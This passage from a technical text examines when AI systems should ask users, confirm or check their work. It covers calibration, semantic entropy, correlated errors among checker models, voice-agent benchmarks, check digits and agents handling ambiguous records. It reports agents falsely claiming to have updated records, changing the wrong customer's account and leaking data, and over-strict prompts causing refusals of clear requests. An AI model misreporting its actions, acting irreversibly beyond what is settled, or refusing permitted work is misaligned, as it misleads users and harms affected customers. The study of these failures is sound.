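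The shop can measure k, L and c, but p comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. Suppose the model reports 99% confidence on 10,000 orders but is right on only 94% of them. Under the rule, a p of 1% means the assistant doesn't ask. The shop saves £6,000 by skipping the questions but loses £18,000 on errors they would have caught. If the model is underconfident, the assistant asks needless questions.

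Real systems can be highly confident in many of their wrong answers. In the question-answering study mentioned earlier, a system that asked only when its stated confidence was below 80 out of 100 would have missed about half of its wrong answers, even after the re-scoring.

The rule also treats k as fixed, although customers who have approved a hundred correct orders may stop reading new ones. It omits the effect of customers rejecting correct orders by mistake, which a designer would have to add to c.

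When the possible loss is very large, the rule requires more precision than the model's confidence can give. If a wrong part could cost £40,000, the break-even probability drops to one in 50,000. An engineer would need hundreds of thousands of marked answers to check whether 99.998% confidence was justified, and would have to start again whenever the model changed. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for similar reasons that testing alone can't justify very high confidence in a system. The shop would do better to ask every time, or to find a check that doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

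### Disagreement among repeated answers

One check is to run the model several times on the same question and measure how much the answers differ. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model with no firm basis for an answer may give a different one each time.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, lists **semantic entropy** among the methods of this kind. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer, and then calculates

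H = −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten runs all give the same answer, H is 0. If five runs give one answer, three a second and two a third, H is about 1.5. The system asks or declines when H passes some cutoff.

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also has an entropy of 0, and the repeated failures in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark showed that this isn't rare.

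Changing the question exposes some of these stable errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. But if a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, its answers are as consistent as a correct pair, so this check misses the error.

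Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models whose weights are public. After correcting for the models' general tendency to answer yes, they found that contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. The check is weaker in the systems a designer would prefer to use, because a model that has learned to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, even when it is wrong.

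### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unusual before anyone relies on the model's answer. It returns an alarm or a score for how unusual the input is. The simplest tests are fixed rules. A train's software can measure the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each camera image and reject those below a limit. More elaborate tests use a second model to estimate how much a new input differs from the training examples. After an alarm, *Planning for Mistakes* recommends disregarding the model or treating its result as low-confidence, and the train can then switch to a backup sensor or slow down.

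Such a test can work where a confidence score fails, because the score may not drop when a model applies what it has learned to a new kind of case. It can also catch some inputs that an attacker has altered. Researchers have shown that a sticker on a platform can make a detector report an obstacle that isn't there.

It is difficult to choose what counts as unusual. A sharp, well-lit picture of a unicyclist passes every test of image quality, even if the training data contained no unicyclists. A test sensitive enough to flag the unicyclist may also flag fresh snow or a repainted platform, and each false alarm delays a train. Many errors also happen on ordinary inputs. The models in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark had trouble counting objects, and a picture of a few objects can be quite ordinary.

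### Doers and checkers

The fourth signal comes from outside the model. In the **doer-checker pattern**, one component, the doer, performs the task. A second, the checker, watches the doer and can substitute another output, fall back to a safer but less useful one, or shut the system down.

Checking a prediction directly is often as hard as making it, and a checker that could always recognise the right answer would make the doer unnecessary. Designers therefore often have the checker monitor effects instead. The controller on Kästner's driverless train brakes when the train leans too far, so it doesn't need to calculate the right speed for a curve. This delays the correction, because the train is already leaning when the controller brakes.

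A written summary or a legal opinion may have no early effect to measure, so organisations often have a second language model check it and accept the output if the two models agree. Agreement is reassuring only if the second model would have caught the first one's errors, and there is now a good deal of evidence about how often second models miss them.

### How often models make the same mistake

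*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

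Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The models they tested are from 2025 or earlier, but if the trend has continued, today's better models are more accurate but less independent checkers.

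The cost of this can be calculated. Suppose the doer accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the checker accepts a share p₂. Gorbett and colleagues show that the share both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take a doer that accepts 10% of false claims and a checker that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both accept 0.5%, so the checker catches 95% of the doer's errors. If the doer shares every one of the checker's errors, both accept 5%, and the checker catches only half. Nothing about the two models' accuracy has changed between these cases.

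Gorbett and colleagues also measured ρ, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example, a checker from the doer's family would then catch about 71% of the doer's errors, and one from a different family about 78%. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps a little, but choosing a more accurate one from the same family can help as much. A same-family checker that accepted 3% of false claims instead of 5% would also catch about 78% of the errors.

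The measured results favoured mixing model families even less. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a different type of classifier, same-family pairs did better, accepting 8.4% compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an organisation can learn far more from testing its own pair on labelled cases than from knowing who made the models.

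Adding more checkers of the same kind helps little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined how nine models judged 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

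Some results look more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as verifiers of other systems' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Even a low overlap could still be higher than chance would produce. If two verifiers each got 10% of cases wrong, independently, they would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

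Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't verify some of the records of the same-model reviews.

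Some of the errors that models share may be reasonable answers, because the marked answer is sometimes a matter of opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of judge. Shared training habits could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the marking. The human raters also disagreed with each other on some items.

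### Checkers that use different evidence

All these checkers read the same text as the doer and learned from similar data. A checker that uses a different source of evidence is less likely to fail on the same cases. For the pressure sensor in the train door, ρ in the formula above should be close to zero, so even a fairly crude sensor may catch errors that a very accurate second camera model would repeat.

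Databases can provide the same kind of independent check on written answers. If an assistant reports that a customer has paid an invoice, a short program can look up the payment in the accounts. The check is independent only if the records came from somewhere other than the assistant. If the assistant itself entered the payment after misreading an email, the lookup will confirm the mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby would build whole systems on this principle. They place as little trust as possible in the AI components and surround them with simpler guards, some of them conventional software that engineers can analyse in full. The main obstacle they identify is that some guards have to perceive their surroundings, which is difficult without AI. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to locate the other vehicles. In such cases they accept guards that use AI for perception, provided that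 simpler or different systems guard those in turn.

A safeguard doesn't have to recognise a mistake if it only checks whether the conditions for an action are met. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that software should block an action when a required detail is missing, when the system can't confirm the current state of affairs, or when nobody has authorised a binding step. For example, a payroll tool might require an employee number, an amount and a reason. The request "give Sarah a bonus" supplies none of these, so the software would block the payment however confident the model was.

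In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, this method blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It scored 75% to 92% for usability on tasks that should have gone ahead, and stricter settings increase safety but reduce usability. The method can detect a gap only if somebody has written a rule for it. For example, if the model fills in a valid employee number for the wrong Sarah and a manager has authorised the bonus, every condition is met and the payment goes through.

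## Repetition, spelling and read-back in voice systems

In a traditional telephone voice system, a speech recogniser returns its best guess at the caller's words with a confidence score, and the software uses the score to choose what to say next. *Robustness in Speech Based Interfaces* (Pearl, 2002) describes the classic scheme, which sorts the scores into three bands.

| Confidence | What the system does | Example |
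|---|---|---|
| Low | Rejects its guess and asks again | "Sorry, what was that?" |
| Middle | Asks for explicit confirmation | "Did you say Boston?" |
| High | Confirms implicitly, or simply acts | "Booking you to Boston. Say 'cancel' if that's wrong." |

With **explicit confirmation**, the user must answer a question before the system goes on. With **implicit confirmation**, the system states what it understood and goes on unless the user objects. Explicit confirmation adds a turn to the conversation every time, and Pearl, who designed voice systems at the speech company Nuance, warned that confirming everything drives people crazy. Implicit confirmation takes almost no time, but because the system treats silence as agreement, it catches an error only if the user is listening, notices the mistake and interrupts.

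The thresholds between the bands should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as in the rule for when a question is worth asking. If an email system mishears a command as "delete", the user may lose a message, so a designer might require a higher score for "delete" than for "next".

The lower threshold turns some misunderstandings into non-understandings. Bohus and Rudnicky found that when their room-booking system ran without human help, rejecting low-confidence guesses raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns. About 40% of the rejected guesses had been correct, so per 1,000 turns the threshold stopped about 42 misunderstandings and discarded about 29 correct interpretations.

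That trade-off was probably worthwhile. Bohus and Rudnicky estimated from the record of which calls succeeded that a misunderstanding did 2.24 times as much damage as a non-understanding. If a non-understanding does one unit of damage, replacing 42 misunderstandings with non-understandings avoids 42 × 1.24, or about 52 units, while the false rejections add 29.

### Recovering when the system hasn't understood

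When a system detects that it has not understood a caller, it has to choose a response. The room-booking study compared ten ways of responding. Each participant phoned the system and tried to complete up to ten bookings. After each non-understanding, the software picked a response at random for one group, while a researcher listening to the call picked one within a second or two for the other. A response succeeded if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

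| Response, chosen at random | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64% |
| Give help, including sample answers (three versions) | 49–59% |
| Repeat the question | 49% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 49% |
| Ask the question again at greater length | 38% |
| Say only that it didn't understand | 36% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 34% |
| Stay silent | 31% |

Moving on to a different question worked best. When the system failed to understand whether a caller wanted a small or a large room, it could propose a particular room instead. The success measure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the system gets credit for understanding the answer to the new question while the old one remains unanswered. But Bohus and Rudnicky point to an earlier study in which human operators often did the same thing and recovered faster. Moving on works only where there is another way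 to reach the same goal, so a bank can't use it when asking who the caller is.

Asking the caller to repeat did badly when the software chose it at random, but it succeeded 53% of the time when the researcher decided when to use it. Repeating the same words helps if a door slammed while the caller was speaking, but not if the wording isn't in the system's grammar, and the researcher could hear which problem had occurred.

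Better choices helped non-native English speakers most, the group the system understood least. They completed 32% of their tasks when responses were random and 57% when the researcher chose them, while native speakers completed 85% either way. The researcher could hear what callers had really said, an advantage no software of the time could match, so the experiment shows that better choices existed but not that software could make them. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, later reported that a deployed system had learned a more effective policy from its own calls.

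### Spelling a name to a voice agent

Today's voice agents are AI systems that talk with callers and use software tools to read or change a company's records. Many process the sound directly, without producing a transcript first, so there is no separate recogniser whose confidence scores a designer could sort into bands. The designer writes instructions in ordinary language about when to ask and what to repeat, and the model decides how to apply them.

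*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well this works on 278 customer-service tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telephone company. A language model plays the customer, and a speech synthesiser voices its lines. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy and make the right changes in a database. To pass, it must leave the database in the correct state and, in some tasks, also tell the customer the right things.

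The researchers ran every task with both clean and realistic audio. In the clean version, the customer had an American accent and never interrupted, and the line was telephone quality with no background noise. In the realistic version, customers had various accents, coughed, interrupted and spoke to other people in the room. There was also street noise, and the line lost about 2% of the sound.

| System | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
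|---|---|---|
| Google voice agent | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI voice agent | 49% | 35% |
| xAI voice agent | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks by text. It could reason at length before answering, which a voice agent can't do without leaving the customer in silence. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, completed 54%, also by text, and the best voice agents nearly matched that on clean audio.

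All the voice agents had instructions to ask customers to spell names, email addresses and identification codes letter by letter, and to ask again if the details didn't match an account. Authentication, where the agent establishes who is calling, was still the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after customers had spelled them, and they could do nothing else without the right account. Some stopped responding after several failed attempts.

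The instruction asked for plain letters rather than code words such as Bravo and Delta, which are easier to tell apart on a bad line. But mishearing caused only some of the failures. Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls, drawn from tasks that the systems had mostly completed under easier conditions, and blamed the agent for 77 of them. The agent's first serious error was a wrong transcription in 26 calls and a reasoning mistake in 29. An agent may hear a corrected letter correctly but fail to put it into the name it heard two turns earlier.

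In 12 of the 77 calls, the agent's first serious error was to make something up. One agent told the customer that it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing. Even a careful customer would have found nothing wrong with that statement, since the address was presumably right. An agent's report of an action is useful only if the software produces it from the database and not from the conversation.

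### Accents and simulated callers

To find out which parts of the realistic condition lowered success rates, Ray and colleagues added each difficulty separately to the shop's tasks. The average success rate fell from 55% to 44% with accents, to 47% with interruptions and other features of natural turn-taking, and to 51% with noise. The effect of accents varied widely between companies' agents. xAI's fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but Google's fell by only one percentage point.

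Ray and colleagues call these results indicative because the accents came from a speech synthesiser. The benchmark also changes the customer's personality along with the accent, as Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*. In Artificial Analysis' adaptation of the public benchmark, described in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the man with a Bengali accent also sounds distracted and far from the microphone, and the man with a French accent is in a hurry and slightly annoyed. Some of the apparent effect of accent may therefore come from manner or sound quality.

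Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 voice systems, varying accent and noise separately from personality, and still found large losses, averaging up to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the loss depended on the system and on what they measured.

Simulated customers differ from real ones in ways that can raise or lower a system's scores. The customers in τ-Voice were more patient than people and never forgot anything, which should raise scores. They also sometimes departed from their instructions, which lowers scores. Reviewers blamed the simulated customer for 14 of the 91 failures. EVA-Bench checks for such departures automatically, and 12% of its calls had to be restarted because the simulated customer made a mistake.

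The most important difference for read-back is that τ-Voice's simulated customers received the agent's words as text instead of hearing them. If an agent read back "Bennett" for "Dennett", the text would show the wrong letter, whereas a person on a noisy street might hear the name they expected. The test therefore leaves out the customer's equivalent of a hear-back error.

### How far newer agents have come

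Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update from the company that built the benchmark, reports that the best score for voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. An xAI model that reasons before it speaks achieved the April score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test in June, the same model scored 52.1%. This 15-point gap means that scores from different testers aren't comparable.

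Artificial Analysis has seen a similar rise in its own tests. In December 2026, its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed 82.8% for Phonic 1.1, 75.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Live and 74.5% for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 running with its Astra model. These appear to be results on the original test, because an older OpenAI model has the same score as in June.

The firm has since moved to τ-Voice 2.0, which has 150 tasks and a stronger model playing the customer. It discards and reruns calls in which the customer contradicts its instructions. Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of its methodology, dates the switch to December 2026. The new score is one of four measures averaged into an overall index. The leaderboard gives the index and the other three measures, which imply τ-Voice 2.0 scores of roughly 87% for Phonic 1.1, about 80% for both Gemini 4 Live and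 GPT-Live-1, and about 30% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model in the March paper. These estimates assume that the preference ratings in the index match the published ones.

The best voice agents now perform about as well as the text model did in the March comparison. But τ-Voice 2.0 uses only two voices for its customers, so this doesn't show whether the agents recognize everyone's speech equally well.

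Success rates are higher still in tests with human callers. In a trial that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August, paid participants phone the agents with requests such as ordering two pizzas. GPT-Realtime-1.5 succeeds in 88% of those calls. The tasks are simpler, and a misspelled name doesn't count as a failure if the caller didn't spell it out and the booking still went through. This scoring rule is reasonable for a pizza order, but it excludes much of what went wrong in authentication.

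A newer test, τ-Entity, covers that problem. The agent phones a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as an email address or the name of a medicine, and decides for itself whether to ask for a repetition, request a spelling or read the value back. Each of the 200 tasks runs three times: on ordinary audio, on a very noisy line and with heavily distorted speech. The agent passes a task only if it gets the value right all three times. An agent that was right 90% of the time in each condition would pass only about 73% of the tasks, if its errors were independent.

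### Check digits

An organisation that issues its own reference numbers can include a **check digit**, an extra digit calculated from the others. If the system mishears the number, the check digit usually won't match the rest, so the system can detect the error without asking the caller anything.

Payment cards use the Luhn check. It doubles every second digit, moving left from the digit next to the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, including the check digit. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

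Suppose a company issues the number 52093 with a check digit at the end. Doubling the 3, the 0 and the 5 gives 6, 0 and 10, and the 10 becomes 1. The total is 1 + 2 + 0 + 9 + 6 = 18, so the check digit has to be 2 and the full number is 520932. The system can then use the check digit to test any number a user says.

| What the system hears | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 520932 (correct) | 1 + 2 + 0 + 9 + 6 + 2 = 20 | Accepts |
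| **9**20932 ("nine" for "five") | 9 + 2 + 0 + 9 + 6 + 2 = 28 | Rejects |
| **25**0932 (first two digits swapped) | 4 + 5 + 0 + 9 + 6 + 2 = 26 | Rejects |
| 52**90**32 (0 and 9 swapped) | 1 + 2 + 9 + 0 + 6 + 2 = 20 | Accepts wrongly |

The check catches every error in a single digit, because no two digits give the same value after doubling. It also catches every swap of neighbouring digits except a swap of 0 and 9. Both keep their value when doubled (9 becomes 18, and 1 + 8 = 9), so it doesn't matter which one the rule doubles. When several digits are wrong, about one number in ten passes by chance.

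The Luhn check catches misheard card numbers just as well when the recogniser has given them high confidence scores. It turns a misunderstanding (an undetected error) into a non-understanding (a detected one), so the system can ask the caller to repeat the number. But it doesn't show which digit is wrong, and it accepts a correctly heard number from the wrong card.

Accuracy figures for speech recognition can hide the need for such a check. Bogavelli and colleagues observe that a confirmation code with one wrong character is unusable but scores almost perfectly on the usual measure, the share of words the recogniser gets wrong.

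### Matching a name against a short list

The system may be able to check a surname, which has no check digit, against a list of possible names. If a caller is asking about tomorrow's appointments at a clinic, the name is probably one of the 30 in the diary. The system can pick the entry that differs from its transcription in the fewest letters.

At the 90% accuracy per letter assumed earlier, a system gets all five letters of a name right only 59% of the time, but it gets at least four right about 92% of the time (0.59 + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴). If every other name on the list differs from the caller's in at least three letters, the right name is still the closest match after one mistake. Choosing the closest match therefore identifies at least about 92% of callers instead of 59%, with no improvement in accuracy per letter.

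Chen and colleagues describe a similar gain in air traffic control. Their software correctly recognised the call sign in 79% of controllers' transmissions and 63% of pilots', and most errors involved only one or two wrong number words. They cite earlier work that achieved over 90% accuracy by using context to limit the call signs the recogniser could choose from.

The method fails when the list contains both Bell and Dell, or when the caller isn't on it. A system that always picks the nearest name will then open the wrong record without checking. It should accept a match only when one name is clearly closer than the rest, and otherwise ask about the letter that differs, as in "Is that B for Bravo or D for Delta?" When the name serves to prove identity, accepting near matches also helps impostors, and reading out the candidates would reveal other patients' names to a stranger. A clinic can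 avoid some of this by asking for a date of birth first, which shortens the list and gives the system a second detail to check.

### Software that checks read-backs

Air traffic controllers leave a substantial share of wrong read-backs uncorrected, so a program that listens to both sides could be useful. Chen and colleagues at MITRE designed one and tested its speech recognition on 6,659 recorded transmissions from Kennedy airport. The design has four steps:

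1. Speech recognition transcribes the controller and the pilot.
2. The program pairs each instruction with its read-back, using the call sign or the timing.
3. It extracts the command and its details, such as "hold short" and a runway, and ignores differences in wording or order.
4. If the details differ or are missing, it waits to see whether the controller corrects the pilot. If not, it sounds a tone and displays the difference.

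The pilot who spoke immediately after an instruction was the right one more than 99% of the time, but pairing instructions with replies by timing would hide the cases in which one pilot accepts a clearance meant for another.

The researchers simulated the alerts for one instruction, to stop short of a runway, and did not include the wait for a correction. The software would have flagged 19 of the 21 read-backs that omitted the instruction, the runway or both. It would also have flagged 18 of the 199 complete read-backs because it had failed to recognise what the pilot said, so about half of its 37 alerts would have been correct.

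That result depends on how common faulty read-backs are. Almost 10% were faulty under the strict rule in this test, but only around 1% of read-backs have wrong content. When errors are this rare, most alerts are false even if the checker is good. Suppose 1% of 10,000 read-backs are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Read-backs | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
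| Wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Correct | 9,900 | 495 |
| All | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are right. In general, if a share p of read-backs is wrong, and the checker catches a share s of those and flags a share f of the correct ones, the share of alerts that are right is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Raising the catch rate to 100% would barely increase the share of alerts that are correct, because only 100 of 595 alerts, or 17%, would be correct. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to about 48%.

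Waiting for the controller spares people unnecessary interruptions, but it makes the remaining alerts less reliable. Chen and colleagues use 40% as the share of errors that go uncorrected in towers. If that share is the same for errors the checker catches and errors it misses, controllers would already have corrected 54 of the 90 errors behind the right alerts. That leaves 36 useful alerts among the same 495 false alarms, so only about 7% of alerts are right, and controllers have good reason to stop paying attention to them.

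MITRE's recogniser was not advanced even by 2017 standards, so a current one should raise fewer false alarms. Designers can also limit alerts to instructions where a mistake is dangerous, or loosen the rule for what counts as a correct read-back. Accepting a read-back that mentions either the runway or the instruction to stop would have removed 12 of the 21 faulty cases in the test, though Chen and colleagues doubt this would be acceptable in practice.

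The same checker would be much more useful where errors are common. A company might run a second recogniser on the recording of a customer spelling an email address, and compare the result with what the voice agent is about to enter. If 10% of the entries were wrong, two thirds of the alerts would be correct at the invented catch and false-alarm rates, and each false alarm would add only one more question. But the catch rate might be lower in practice, because both recognisers would be working from the same noisy line.

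## When an AI agent should look again or ask what the user meant

An **AI agent** is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools that read or change outside systems. An airline's agent might search the bookings and then cancel one. If it guesses wrong about what the user wants, it might cancel a flight someone still wants to take. When an agent is unsure, it can ask the user, but it can often look up the answer instead.

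Whether the agent should look again or ask depends on what causes the doubt. If a user writes "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the airline has two reservations under that name, the request is ambiguous. No search can show which one the user means, so the agent has to ask. If a user writes "delete the folder Q3 Drafts, it is empty" but the folder contains a file, the agent can discover the false assumption by looking. It should then report the file and ask whether to go ahead. If a user asks to move to the next flight to Boston without saying when it leaves, the agent can find the time in the timetable without asking.

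At least in customer service, agents more often lack information about outside systems than about the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned outside systems and 10.9% concerned the user.

Searching helps much less when the records are incomplete. Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in which a human operator knew facts that appeared in neither the request nor the records. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. To keep an agent from searching forever in such cases, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one limited check, after which the agent either continues or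 hands the case to a person.

### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, turn these intuitions into a rule. They start from a linguistic idea, presupposition, which is whatever a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits the name. They call an action licensed if every such assumption reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

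- **Settled:** the agent has seen that the assumption holds. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- **Resolved:** the agent has raised the doubt, and the user has said which reservation to cancel or has explicitly authorised the action as it stands.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has acted and told the user about the doubt while the user can still reverse the action.

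What an agent has seen isn't always enough to settle an assumption. Zhao and colleagues define the agent's evidence as the set of database states that could have produced what it saw. An assumption is settled if it is true in all of those states, refuted if it is true in none of them, and open otherwise.

Suppose a search shows one reservation for Sophia Silva and the line "total_matches: 2". The total means there are two matching reservations, so the assumption that she has only one is false, and the agent must not cancel the one it can see. If the search tool instead returns only the first match and no total, the agent can't tell whether she has one reservation or two. The assumption then remains unconfirmed, even if she has only one.

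American law has long applied a similar rule to human agents. The 1958 restatement of agency law, which Zhao and colleagues cite, says that an agent is ordinarily not authorised to act on an instruction if they should realise that it has conflicting interpretations.

Disclosure is the least reliable of the three routes in practice. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 models, 12 went ahead despite a visible count of two matches. Of those 12, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs where they went ahead.

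### Why caution cannot make up for a poor search tool

An agent can't be more careful with two matching records than with one if its tools make the two situations look the same. Suppose one database has a single Sophia Silva reservation, another has two, and the search tool returns the same thing for both. The agent chooses its first step from the user's request, which is the same in both cases. It chooses its second step from the request and the first search result, which are also the same, and so on. At every step before its first question, the agent is therefore as likely to act with one database as with the other.

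The two databases may differ slightly in what they reveal, perhaps through an odd booking number. Let α₁ and α₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts before asking anything when there are one and two matches. Then

|α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε

where ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two databases give to any set of possible search histories. If ε is 0.05, the agent's rate of acting can differ by at most five percentage points between the two cases.

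The bound also applies to safeguards added later. A line in the prompt, a software gate or a second model that reads the same search results will reduce wrong cancellations only by stopping correct ones equally often. Only a tool that reveals new information can help tell the wrong cancellations from the correct ones.

### What agents do when a second record exists

Zhao and colleagues tested how agents behave with different search tools. They wrote 16 request templates covering 14 fields, including travel. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action, and its prompt described only its role. The researchers kept the request the same and varied the search results. They ran 36 earlier models, usually 80 times per condition, and three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

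| What exists and what the search returns | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One match, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two matches, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, but the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two matches, the first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
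| Two matches, both shown | 20% | 0% |

The earlier models acted in 54% of runs when the search only counted the second match, and in 20% when it listed both. Most of these models could report the count correctly when asked, so not knowing about the second match doesn't explain the difference. They went ahead with the record they could see. The earlier models acted in 8% of runs where they opened the second record first, and in 74% of runs where they didn't open it.

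Opening the record may not be what kept models from acting, since a cautious model is more likely both to look and to hold back. But more reasoning changed both behaviors within a single model. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% of runs and acted in 3%, though it still acted on nearly every request that had only one match. The newest models opened the counted record every time.

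The row with the note illustrates the bound. The note warned that other matches might exist but did not show whether they did. It led the newest models to ask in most runs, but they asked just as readily when there was only one reservation, acting in 4% to 13% of those runs.

A stricter prompt had a similar side effect. It included an added line telling the agent to ask whenever a description fitted several records or a record contradicted the user. When a count of two was displayed, the earlier models then acted in 9% of runs, down from 54%. But 16 of the 36 models also stopped carrying out most clear requests, and only seven became cautious in the right cases while still acting on the rest.

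Models handled false assumptions better when the assumption concerned the record they were about to change. In a second set of 16 templates, the user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the folder contained one item. The 27 models that reliably acted when the folder really was empty deleted the folder with one item in 67% of runs if the user said nothing about its contents. Wrongly calling it empty prompted the models to check, and they deleted it in 28% of runs.

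In the Sophia Silva case, a false statement had the opposite effect. The search reported two matches, but adding "there is only one" to the request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78% among the 18 models that acted reliably on a single match. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier models check what a user says about the record they are looking at but accept statements about other records without checking. The newest models never acted on a false statement of either kind.

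### The wrong-account experiment

The search tool in τ-bench's online shop finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. This causes no trouble in the original test because no two customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of the shop's tasks and ran 13 earlier models, with another model playing the customer.

When the tool returned the other customer's account, the agents changed that account in about a quarter of conversations, for example by cancelling an order. They also revealed some of the other customer's data in 92% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did little better, changing the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations. They had stopped every time a count showed a second record, but this tool gave no count.

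The researchers then compared other versions of the tool, with customers who could give their street address if the agent asked.

| What the tool returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only customer of that name | – | – | 66.0% |
| The first match, which is the wrong person | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
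| Every match, with the house number partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matches one account | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match helped, but many agents opened both accounts to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. Partly hiding the house numbers created a different leak. Agents read out the options so that the customer could choose, and in 64% of the conversations where this was possible they named the other person's street. (The table counts only fuller disclosures.)

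The street check avoids this because the agent never sees the candidates. It asks for the street, and the tool compares the answer with its records. When the customer is truthful and knows the address, the design guarantees the two zeros, so only the completion rate needed an experiment. It stayed level with the one-customer case. A stranger who knows the address would also pass, so a real shop would still need a proper identity check.

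Asking for the street was useful because it differed between the two accounts. In the earlier runs, most customers could give only a name and zip code. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. None followed an answer that singled out the account, and ten followed a reply that did not distinguish between the two accounts.

Few real tools are as bad as the shop's. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly returned just the first of several possible matches. A milder fault affected 40% of the non-benchmark tools that limit how many results they return. They gave no sign that more results existed, usually because a programmer had wrapped a service that does report this and dropped that part of the reply. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, so they would show both Sophia Silvas. The finding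 that a quarter of conversations led to a wrong change therefore applies to cases where the tool has hidden the right customer, which should be rare.

### Agents that go ahead when they should stop, and stop when they should go ahead

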